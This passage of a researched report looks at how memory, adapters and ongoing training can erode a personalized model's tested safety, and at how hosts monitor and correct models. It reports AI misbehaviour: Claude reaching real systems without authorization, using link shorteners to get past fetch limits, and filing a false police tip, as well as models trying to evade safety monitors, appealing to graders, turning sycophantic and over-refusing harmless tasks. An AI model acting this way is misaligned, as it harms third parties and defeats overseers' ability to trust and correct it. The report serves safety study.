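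| Per-user state | What still matches the tested model | What differs | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text or a saved cache | All the weights | The context | Whenever software writes or edits a note |
| Adapter | The base weights | Corrections added in many layers | After each training run |
| Full private copy | The design | Possibly every weight | After each training run |
| Weights that change in use | The starting point | More and more of the weights | Possibly several times a day |

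### Memory changes behaviour while the weights stay fixed

Stored text is easier to correct than a model's weights, but a test run with an empty memory can still fail to show how the model will behave for a user whose memory is full.

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared how often five models gave harmful answers with and without information about the user. The information came from the chat histories of ten invented people, who had talked about ordinary things such as hobbies and work. Five memory systems took notes on these chats and retrieved three notes for each new request. The researchers sent harmful requests from existing safety tests, both with the notes and in the same prompt with no information about the user, and an automatic judge counted the harmful answers.

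| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory, across the five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Memory made all 25 combinations less safe, although the notes were true and harmless. Guo and colleagues think the notes make an innocent reading of a request seem more likely. A model given a note that its user goes hiking, for example, may treat a dangerous question about fire as one about campfires. When the researchers added chats about a single theme, such as money worries, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. A test with randomly chosen notes could therefore miss the worst pairings of notes and requests. The models tested are no longer current, and newer ones may handle memory better.

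Memory can also make a model more sycophantic, or too ready to agree with its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it about 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes and checked how often the reply found no fault with the person asking. Adding a memory profile of the user was associated with a 45% increase in such replies for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added conversation was synthetic and unrelated to the user. A test with an empty context can therefore mislead even if the memory contains nothing personal.

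*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three memory systems with models that read the old chats directly, and reports more sycophancy with the memory systems. A substantial part of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from the conversation, perhaps because a short note keeps the user's opinion and drops the doubts around it.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates. The median of 18 models failed 98% of the sycophancy cases and 53% of the cases where the model should have kept a memory from one part of a user's life out of another. However, the researchers had searched for cases that make models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any of three answers failed, so the results don't measure how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use.

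The attempted fixes are more useful to a provider. One retrieved only memories that closely resemble the question. Its strictest setting reduced failures from sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. A provider that tested only for sycophancy would think it had solved the problem, even though the system had mostly stopped using helpful memories.

Personal information can also make a model too cautious. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks when given no information about the user, 38.1% when given a short biography, and 46.0% when the biography also mentioned a mental health condition. Since personal information can make a model more or less cautious, a provider can't estimate a personalized model's safety by adding a fixed margin to the base model's score.

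### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues were the first to show clearly that ordinary fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training. Ten harmful examples were enough to undo much of it, and harmless data also weakened it. After training on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of test requests, up from 5.5%. For a small Llama 2 model, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

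*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) confirms the effect with narrower data. Small Llama 2 and Mistral models became more likely to comply with harmful requests after training on school mathematics, on judging whether a text is positive or negative, or on code. The paper treats this as catastrophic forgetting, so replay may help here too. The lawyer's nightly training could include examples of refusals along with her contracts.

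Narrow training can also have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared if the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. So the model seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as a coding habit. Training on contracts that quietly disadvantage the other side may have a similar effect, which would be worth testing.

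Updating a model during use carries the same risk. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) measured how many harmful requests a model answered at least once in ten tries. They found that briefly training the model on only the user's request raised that share from 4% to 17% on average, though the larger models barely changed.

Most of these experiments used models that are small or several years old. The lawyer's adapter for a 70-billion-weight model may well be sturdier, especially since her contracts contain little that resembles a dangerous request. But tests on the base model can't confirm that, so someone has to test the adapter itself.

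### Four remedies for evaluations that expire

In January 2026, the Oxford initiative argued that a safety evaluation of a continually learning model stays valid for only a limited time. It gave the example of an imaginary programming assistant that passes its tests and then learns from users for six months. The assistant picks up hacking techniques from security researchers with legitimate questions. It also learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often. It might also learn to recognize tests and behave more carefully during them.

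These cases are hypothetical, but Cursor's Composer has already drifted in a similar way by learning to ask questions instead of making risky edits. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, warn more generally that a previously safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour if someone manipulates its data or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

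The Oxford initiative suggests four responses, none of them fully developed.

**Limits on drift** would require a new evaluation once a model moves too far from its tested state, but that distance is hard to measure. A small change in the weights can matter more than a large one. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes earlier research on "safety basins", regions of possible weights within which a model stays safe and outside which its safety collapses abruptly. A limit on weight changes would also miss changes in memory, because stored text doesn't alter the weights. Measuring changes in behaviour on a fixed set of requests makes more sense, but enforcing the limit would then require running the tests regularly anyway.

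**Update logs** record what a model learned and when. They can't prevent a fault, but they make its cause much easier to find. Suppose the lawyer keeps every nightly adapter for a year and notices a fault in the latest one. She can test the version from the middle of the year, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and keep halving. If the fault persisted once it appeared, she will find the night it began in about nine tests. She can then check that day's training examples, remove the suspicious ones and retrain. The log has to contain or refer to her clients' documents, so it needs as much protection as they do.

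Logs also matter when a system adapts by changing text, such as its own instructions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with an agent system that could edit its instructions. Researchers gave it test tasks that rewarded ignoring a security check on websites, and it added a standing instruction to ignore the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further development on tasks without that reward, so going back a single version would not have helped.

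**Separating fixed and changing parts** means keeping the safety behaviour in components that learning can't alter. An unmerged adapter leaves the base weights untouched, but its corrections still affect every answer, including refusals. The Oxford initiative acknowledges that current models have no boundary between "safety weights" and "capability weights". The memory experiments also indicate that new context can change what the model refuses, even if every weight is fixed. So separation makes a change easy to undo, but doesn't show that the change was safe.

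**Continuous certification** replaces a single approval with ongoing tests. The Oxford initiative objects that the model might learn from the tests how to pass them. A provider can largely prevent this by testing a copy with learning switched off and keeping the test requests out of all training data. On the example server, generating 400-token answers to 1,000 test requests with a personal adapter would cost about 28 cents. Testing a million users' adapters would cost about $280,000 a night, but a provider can reduce this by testing a sample, since most adapters won't have changed much since the day before.

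The Oxford initiative also hopes that researchers will eventually be able to check, after every update, the internal mechanisms that produce refusals. Such checks could reveal damage before it affects behaviour. Existing methods for studying these mechanisms mostly describe a fixed model, so behavioural tests remain the practical choice.

### Two attempts at guaranteed updates

Ideally, a developer could prove in advance that no update will break a safety property, and then skip the repeated tests. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give a precise definition of this. Let φ be a score for bad behaviour on one input, where lower is better, and let δ be the highest acceptable average. An update method is safe if

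`for every possible new dataset: average of φ after the update ≤ δ`

The guarantee must hold whatever the new data contains, including data from someone trying to cause harm. The method first finds a region of weights around the original model in which every point meets the limit. Ordinary training then produces an update, and if the updated weights fall outside the region, software moves them to the nearest point inside it. If the model has to preserve several abilities, the updated weights must stay where the regions for all those abilities overlap.

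Finding the largest such region exactly is too hard, so the researchers use simple shapes, such as a box that gives each weight a permitted range. They then calculate the worst score any point in the box could produce. This calculation is conservative, so the box may leave out many safe updates the lawyer would want. The researchers tested the method on image recognition, hate speech classification and adapting models to new languages, where it matched or beat existing methods for preventing forgetting.

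The guarantee covers only the behaviour that φ measures. It also concerns an average, so a model could meet the limit overall and still fail badly on one rare kind of request. The developer can't test every possible input, so the average has to be estimated from a sample. With 1,000 test requests that played no part in choosing the region, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) adds a margin of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. To guarantee a failure rate below 5%, the measured worst case would have to be below about 1%. The experiments used accuracy on a task as the score, but it is much harder to write a formula for whether a model gives careful legal advice.

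The method in *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) guarantees instead that the tested file stays recoverable. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, and each stands for a small range of numbers that round to it. If neighbouring values are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14, anything between 0.08 and 0.12 rounds to 0.10. The method moves each weight only within its range, called a cell, so rounding the updated model always gives back the original file, bit for bit. The width of the cell limits how far each weight can move. The update is a separate file that the user can remove.

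The cells have a surprising amount of room. On published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method stored 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. But Liu and colleagues state that tests of the original file don't carry over to the updated model. Over a full cycle of six updates, scores on three general tests fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and the score on a fourth fell by 13.7. In another experiment, they took an update whose training had gone badly wrong and forced every weight back into its cell, but the model still predicted text extremely poorly. Limiting how far each weight moves therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because billions of small changes can add up.

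An ordinary unmerged adapter also leaves the original file intact and is easy to remove, so the lawyer already has most of what in-cell learning guarantees. In-cell learning would add a limit on each weight, which helps but can't replace a test.

### A routine for testing each user's state

A provider with many personalized models, or a user with one, can follow the same basic routine:

1. Give every state a version number. The record should identify the base model, adapter, memory file, retrieval software and settings, because a change to any of them can change the answers. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend versioned logs that leave out personal data where possible.
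2. Build a fixed test set and keep it out of training. It should include requests the model ought to refuse, similar but harmless requests it ought to accept, false statements it ought to correct, and the user's own rules. For the lawyer, that means some contracts with a public body and some without.
3. Run the whole set on the base model with no personal state, to learn what is normal.
4. After each update, run the set again with the user's adapter and memory loaded. If the results get worse, run it with each of them alone to see which is responsible.
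5. Keep the previous version in service until the new one passes, and go back to it if a problem appears later.

The threshold for rejecting an update has to allow for chance, because the same model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose the base model fails 2% of the 1,000 requests, or about 20, and the provider rejects any update with 34 or more failures. An unchanged model would still fail that many about once in 400 runs. With nightly tests, the lawyer would get roughly one false alarm a year, but a provider with a million users would get 2,500 a night. Rejecting an update only if it also fails a repeat test would reduce the 2,500 to about six. A few kinds of failure, such as revealing one client's secrets to another, are serious enough that a single instance should be enough to reject the update.

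In a single run, this threshold would catch about 85% of updates that doubled the failure rate to 4%, but it would miss most smaller increases. Those can accumulate, so the provider should always compare new versions with the original model. If it compared each version with the previous night's, a model could get slightly worse every week without ever failing the test.

Old adapters take little storage space, but a user who goes back to one loses everything the model has learned since. The lawyer should keep her recent corrections in a text file until the new adapter has passed its tests. Keeping old adapters also makes deletion harder, because if a client asks her to erase a document, she must also delete or retrain every saved adapter that learned from it.

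A developer can do some of this testing before it offers personalization. It could create several hundred realistic user histories, train an adapter on each, and test the resulting models. This would test the update process as well as the model. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do within a given time. For a personalized service, the developer could ask how an ordinary user's model might change over a year.

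### How many adapters to sample

Suppose a fault affects 1% of a provider's adapters, and the provider tests a random sample of n. Each adapter has a 99% chance of being free of the fault, so the chance of missing the fault entirely is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

`0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1`

The provider therefore has to sample 299 adapters. This number depends on how common the fault is and hardly at all on how many users there are, so 299 is enough for ten thousand users or ten million.

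| Share of adapters with the fault | Adapters to sample for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the share. At 28 cents each, testing 299 adapters costs about $84.

The calculation assumes that the test always detects the fault in an affected adapter. If it does so 85% of the time, as in the example above, the provider needs to test 351 adapters. The provider must also sample at random from all users. Volunteers may differ from other users, and a provider that samples only its most active customers could miss faults in accounts with little data.

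A clean sample of 299 shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of adapters have the fault, but among a million users that could still mean nearly 10,000 people are affected. If the fault affects only lawyers, and one user in a thousand is a lawyer, the sample will probably contain no lawyers. The provider can address this by sampling each important group separately, or by testing more often where a fault would do the most damage.

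Sampling is best at finding faults in the process that makes the adapters, such as a training setting that weakens refusals for many people. To find a fault that exists only in one person's adapter, someone has to test that adapter, and the lawyer is in the best position to judge whether their adapter handles indemnities correctly.

### Who has to test

In the European Union, the legal duties for a modified model depend partly on who counts as its provider. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them and have a copyright policy, among other things. Providers of the most advanced models, classified as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

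The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model changed after release as the same model if the original provider, or someone acting on its behalf, made the change. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. A company that updates such a shared model every few hours therefore can't meet this duty with only a test it did before release.

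A company or person that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Someone who can't find or estimate that figure can instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

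The lawyer's training is far below these limits. One training pass over her two million tokens, with an adapter on the example model, takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Even the lowest fallback threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², is about 60,000 times higher. Training on her full archive every night for a year would still take less than 1/150 of that threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

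The criterion is easy to apply, but it measures the size of a modification rather than its effect. The Commission chose the threshold because it expects a modification that large to change a model significantly, but a small modification can also be dangerous. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to undo much of a model's safety training, which takes far less computation than training the lawyer's adapter. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and they call the threshold "indicative" and leave room to judge each case separately. Even so, someone who fine-tunes an open model at home will rarely acquire these duties.

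It is less clear who modified the model when the adapter is hosted. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this, and gives fine-tuning through a provider's service as an example. If the provider trains and stores the lawyer's adapter and never gives her the file, one can reasonably argue that the provider made the change. The provider would then have to include personalized versions in its risk assessment. If the same adapter were on her laptop, it would count as her own modification.

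The guidelines don't cover who is liable if something goes wrong. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considers this question for models that users can permanently change. In its main example, a developer takes effective steps to keep a model from discriminating by race. A software company then adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent uses the adapted version for a long time. Without anyone intending it, the agent's use teaches the model to discriminate illegally against clients.

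A case can be made for blaming the agent, the software company or the developer. The agent caused the change but probably couldn't have recognized or prevented it. The software company knew the risks of the insurance industry and chose to sell a model that learns. The developer understands the model best, but its version worked properly. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that AI labs are convenient to regulate today because they have both expertise and control. Learning during use could give more control to people who know much less about models. He thinks it would also weaken rules that focus on how a company develops its models, since important changes would happen after release.

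Wilf-Townsend considers several responses without settling on one. He finds it easy to hold users responsible if they deliberately modify a model to break the law, though some would be hard to catch or unable to pay. For accidental changes, regulators might monitor individual users' models, which would threaten privacy, or restrict how developers let their models learn.

Knowledge and control are less separated when the provider hosts the adapter, because the provider can decide which weights training may change, run tests the user could not write, and refuse to serve an update that fails. It seems fair to expect the provider to test for general dangers and the user to test for errors in her own field. On a home computer, nobody can divide the testing this way for her. The developer of an open model could help by publishing a test set and the original model's scores, so that the lawyer could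 run the tests overnight after training. She will usually still answer to her clients for a missing indemnity cap, whoever is responsible for the model, so she has good reason to test for that error herself.

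## Monitoring and correcting hosted and local models

Tests will miss some faults, so someone also has to notice and correct problems while a model is in use. A host, a company that runs a model on its own servers for other people, is well placed to do both because every request passes through those servers. If the lawyer's assistant put one client's terms in a letter to another, the host could in principle block the letter, check whether it had happened to other users, and withdraw the version of the model that wrote it. If the model ran on her laptop, only the lawyer could notice the mistake, and she could correct only her own copy.

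### Recording and screening requests

A host can store each request with the model's reply and actions, then search these transcripts later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, which found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reported that two of the three organizations hadn't noticed. The title is misleading, since Claude already had internet access. Without Anthropic's records, those two organizations might never have found out.

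Searching records finds harm only after it happens. A host can try to prevent harm by running classifiers, models that sort text into categories, on every request and reply. In January 2025, Anthropic published a test of classifiers designed to block help with weapons, especially chemical ones. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attempts to get around Claude's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by about 24% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest the next month, four people still passed all eight challenges.

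An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable, so the host also has to screen its actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Reading internal activity

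A host also has access to the numbers a model computes while it works. The simplest way to use them is a probe, which calculates a score for each token:

`score = w · h + c`

Here h is the list of numbers that one layer produces for the token. The list w and the constant c come from training on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless exchanges. In the example model with 70 billion weights, h has 8,192 numbers, so a probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, compared with 140 billion for the model itself. A host can therefore run many probes on all its traffic with little extra computation. In January 2026, Anthropic described a screening system that combined probes with ordinary classifiers. It needed a fortieth of the computation of the classifier Anthropic compared it with, and refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

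Another method is to train a model to translate its own internal activity into readable text, as Anthropic has done with Claude. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that such tools are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement is fairly credible, because the team builds the tools and would like them to succeed.

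Personal adapters could make these monitors less reliable. An adapter changes the numbers in many layers, so a probe that works on the base model may give wrong results on an adapted one. A host would have to test its probes on a sample of adapted models as well as the base model.

### Linking accounts and suspending them

Some misuse can be detected only by comparing many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, then training their own models on the replies. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. Only a host could have connected the accounts, though Anthropic competes with these companies and so isn't a neutral source.

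A host can suspend an account once it finds abuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company usually detects suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies who is behind it if possible, bans the accounts, and then uses the findings to improve its safeguards. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity.

A banned user can still open another account or use someone else's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, the credentials a company's software uses to access its account. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Requests made with a stolen key initially look to the host like a legitimate customer's.

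### Correcting a model for everyone

The host's most powerful tool is replacing the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with users, although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Hundreds of millions of people got the correction without doing anything.

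A developer can also return to an earlier version of a model during training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had apparently learned to appeal to whoever might be grading it. Anthropic resumed training from an earlier version and changed the training tasks.

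Personal adapters complicate rollbacks because each one depends on a particular base model. A host that restored last week's base model would also have to restore every user's matching adapter.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information about a real murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer.

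According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told Claude not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so it did little damage. The police still called the delay "unacceptable".

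Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this as one of several kinds of unintended action, all with minimal real-world effects. In another, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

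Anthropic took ten weeks to find the tip, even though it controlled the model, the servers, the instructions and the logs. A month before finding it, Anthropic had acknowledged a likely reason for such delays. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews 5% of its transcripts with a monitor that detects 90% of incidents, it has a 4.5% chance of finding any particular incident.

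Reviewing more transcripts doesn't fully solve the problem. The search of 141,000 transcripts missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

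That is one such incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts. If the second stage had wrongly flagged just one transcript in a thousand, people would have had to review 9,200 false alarms to find four real cases. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks, and those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

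What a search finds also depends on what the company is looking for. Anthropic published the results of the large search on September 9, nineteen days before it found the police tip. A search for break-ins wouldn't necessarily find a polite message in a web form.

Outside investigators can reduce the risk that a host overlooks its own mistakes. For example, Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks to investigate the break-ins. METR would be able to read transcripts from before and after the incidents, and employees would be allowed to share confidential information.

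If training penalizes a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. To avoid rewarding evasion, Anthropic modified the monitor it uses during training. In a separate experiment, its researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. A personal model that trains every night should therefore not learn directly from its monitor's warnings, but the lawyer can use them to decide which examples to leave out of training.

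### Tracing a harmful act to a user's saved state

When a personalized model does something harmful, an overseer has to find out whether the cause was the base model or something stored for that user. This is easier with some forms of per-user state than with others.

| Form of state | Can a person read it? | How to test it | What deleting one fact requires | How to trace a harmful act to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
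| Stored text | Yes | Run requests with the notes in the context | Removing every copy and any cache made from it | Replace one note at a time and repeat the request |
| Saved KV cache | No, only the text it came from | Recompute it from the text and compare | Changing the text and rebuilding the cache | Trace the original text instead |
| Adapter | No | Run requests with and without it | Retraining without the fact | Switch it off, then retrain without suspected examples |
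| Full private copy | No | Compare its answers with the base model's | Retraining from an earlier version | Compare saved versions |

Being able to read a note doesn't mean being able to predict its effect. As the experiments on memory and safety found, true and harmless notes can make a model more likely to answer a dangerous request. Qiu defines the effect of one item in a way that an overseer can measure:

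`effect = average result with all the items − average result with that item replaced`

Suppose the assistant leaves out the indemnity cap in 40 of 100 drafts. The lawyer then substitutes neutral text for an old note about a client who disliked caps, and the assistant leaves out the cap in 5 of 100. The note accounts for 35 percentage points of the original 40% failure rate.

This method can miss duplicates. If two notes contain the same information and either is enough to cause the error, replacing only one has no effect, so neither appears responsible. Qiu suggests averaging each note's effect over the different orders in which the notes could be added. Whichever of the two comes first adds 35 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 17.5 points.

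An overseer can't read a saved cache but can check it relatively easily by recomputing it, as long as someone has kept the text and the exact model version. The two caches should match apart from small rounding differences, so a large mismatch means the file is damaged or came from something else. This doesn't work for a compressed cache produced by training, so the overseer has to test its effects, as with an adapter.

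For an adapter, the first step is to repeat the request with the adapter switched off. If the harmful behaviour disappears, the adapter contributed to it, but the cause could be any of its training examples or several together. The lawyer could retrain the adapter 400 times, leaving out a different one of her 400 corrections each time. If each run cost as much as a full pass over her notes, about 80 cents, the whole check would cost $320, which is affordable after a serious failure but not every day. Like replacing notes, this method could also miss duplicates.

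### When the host keeps no records

Some business customers have agreements under which the host doesn't keep their requests or replies after processing them. A law firm might insist on this. The host can still run classifiers while it processes a request, and it can keep the classifier's verdict without keeping the text. But it can't search the text later for a kind of misuse it has only just learned about. Anthropic found the January break-in and the police tip by searching old transcripts, which it couldn't have done without records.

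The firm can partly make up for this by keeping the transcripts itself. If something goes wrong, it can search them and decide what to show the host. This protects clients from the host's staff and helps with honest mistakes, but it doesn't help if the firm itself is misusing the model.

The operator of an attested server isn't meant to see requests, so any screening has to run inside the sealed software. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, lets only predefined logs and measurements leave the server. Requests arrive through an outside relay with single-use credentials that don't identify the user, so Apple can't easily connect suspicious requests to one another or to an account.

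A sealed server could still refuse dangerous requests and report how many it had refused. It could also test a user's adapter before loading it and reveal only whether the adapter had passed. However, publishing the sealed software for outsiders to inspect also lets attackers study the filter. The operator can still replace the model for everyone by publishing new software and shutting down the old version.

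### Open weights can't be recalled

When someone downloads open weights and runs them at home, the developer doesn't see the requests, can't link one user to another and has no account to suspend. It can publish an improved version but can't make anyone install it.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released an open model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. By then, people had downloaded the weights and some had uploaded them elsewhere, so even a withdrawal this quick could not recall every copy.

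Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use, but users usually want security fixes because the flaws put them at risk. Someone who uses a model to harm others has no reason to install a version that refuses. Even a well-meaning user may stay with the old version to keep a personal adapter working.

If the model runs on a rented server, the cloud company still has some control over it, but no company has an equivalent role when the model runs on a user's laptop. The cloud company usually doesn't look at what its customers' models write, but it knows who pays for the machine and can end the rental. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose "cloud governance", which would involve cloud companies in overseeing AI systems.

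A released model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Goemans and colleagues cite a method that combines many attempts at a problem and lets a Qwen model with 4 billion weights match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. If someone discovers such a method after release, the developer can't undo the release. This weakens an argument developers sometimes make, that an open model is safe to release because stronger hosted models exist, even though models that fit on home computers do trail the best hosted ones.

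### Safeguards built in before release

The developer of an open model has to do most of the safety work before release. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests prevents casual misuse, but people who have the weights can remove this kind of safeguard.

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation. The filtered models scored much lower than unfiltered ones on tests of the subject and about the same on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on it, over ten times more than models with safeguards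 added after training could withstand.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in their context. This matters for a personal model, which may search the web or a large collection of files for its user. Filtering also works best when the danger lies in specific facts, and is less promising for problems such as rudeness or a willingness to deceive, which don't depend on rare technical knowledge. A filter for dangerous biology could also remove material that a medical researcher needs.

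Developers can also try to misuse a model before releasing it. In August 2025, before publishing its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than OpenAI's hosted o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI considered this result in deciding to release the weights. Such a test is useful, but it covers only the methods available at the time, while the weights remain available indefinitely.

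### The case against central oversight

The powers that let a host catch misuse also let it make mistakes or act against its users. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited what Claude Fable 5 could do for people developing advanced AI models, without making the limits visible to them. Anthropic said "We made the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and made the safeguards visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the safeguards. Earlier in the year, developers had complained that unannounced changes had made Anthropic's programming tool worse.

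Hidden limits like these are especially troublesome for someone who tests a personal model. If the lawyer's test scores fall overnight, she may blame her latest corrections when the actual cause is a safeguard the host changed. But OpenAI was able to fix its flattering update in a few days because it, too, could change the model for everyone without asking.

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern predicts that a hosted assistant will tend to serve its owner over its user, because hosts will make money by showing users ads, selling them subscriptions and eventually replacing them. The prediction is based on incentives, not evidence of manipulation, and hosts also have reasons to keep their customers' trust. But a user would struggle to tell whether a host had made its model slightly more favourable to an advertiser, whereas a model with fixed weights on her own machine can't change in this way.

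Storing records also creates risk. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. The order stayed in force until September. It didn't cover business customers whose data OpenAI had agreed not to keep, so having no stored records protected them.

Central control can spread mistakes too. Goemans and colleagues warn of a "monoculture", in which a few models become so common that a subtle flaw in one of them turns up everywhere. A host can correct such a flaw quickly once it is discovered, but until then it affects everyone who uses the model.

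A model that runs locally can still be monitored. *Guardian Angels* proposes that a personal model should screen all its user's incoming messages for fraud and manipulation. The lawyer could also have software stop her agent before it submits any form, so that she can approve each one herself. This is practical for one person with one agent, though it would be impractical for Anthropic across millions of test runs. The rule would have given her a chance to stop a false tip like Claude's.

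For less obvious cases, a monitor could learn her standards. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026) describes a monitor that turns users' reports of mistakes into written rules without changing its underlying model. It can add narrower rules where similar cases need different answers. For example, sharing information with a colleague may be fine for routine coordination but not when it includes a client's insurance details that the colleague doesn't need.

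A general rule based on one report may be wrong, so LiSA gives each general rule a cautious confidence score:

`confidence = lower quantile of Beta( 1 + s, 1 + f )`

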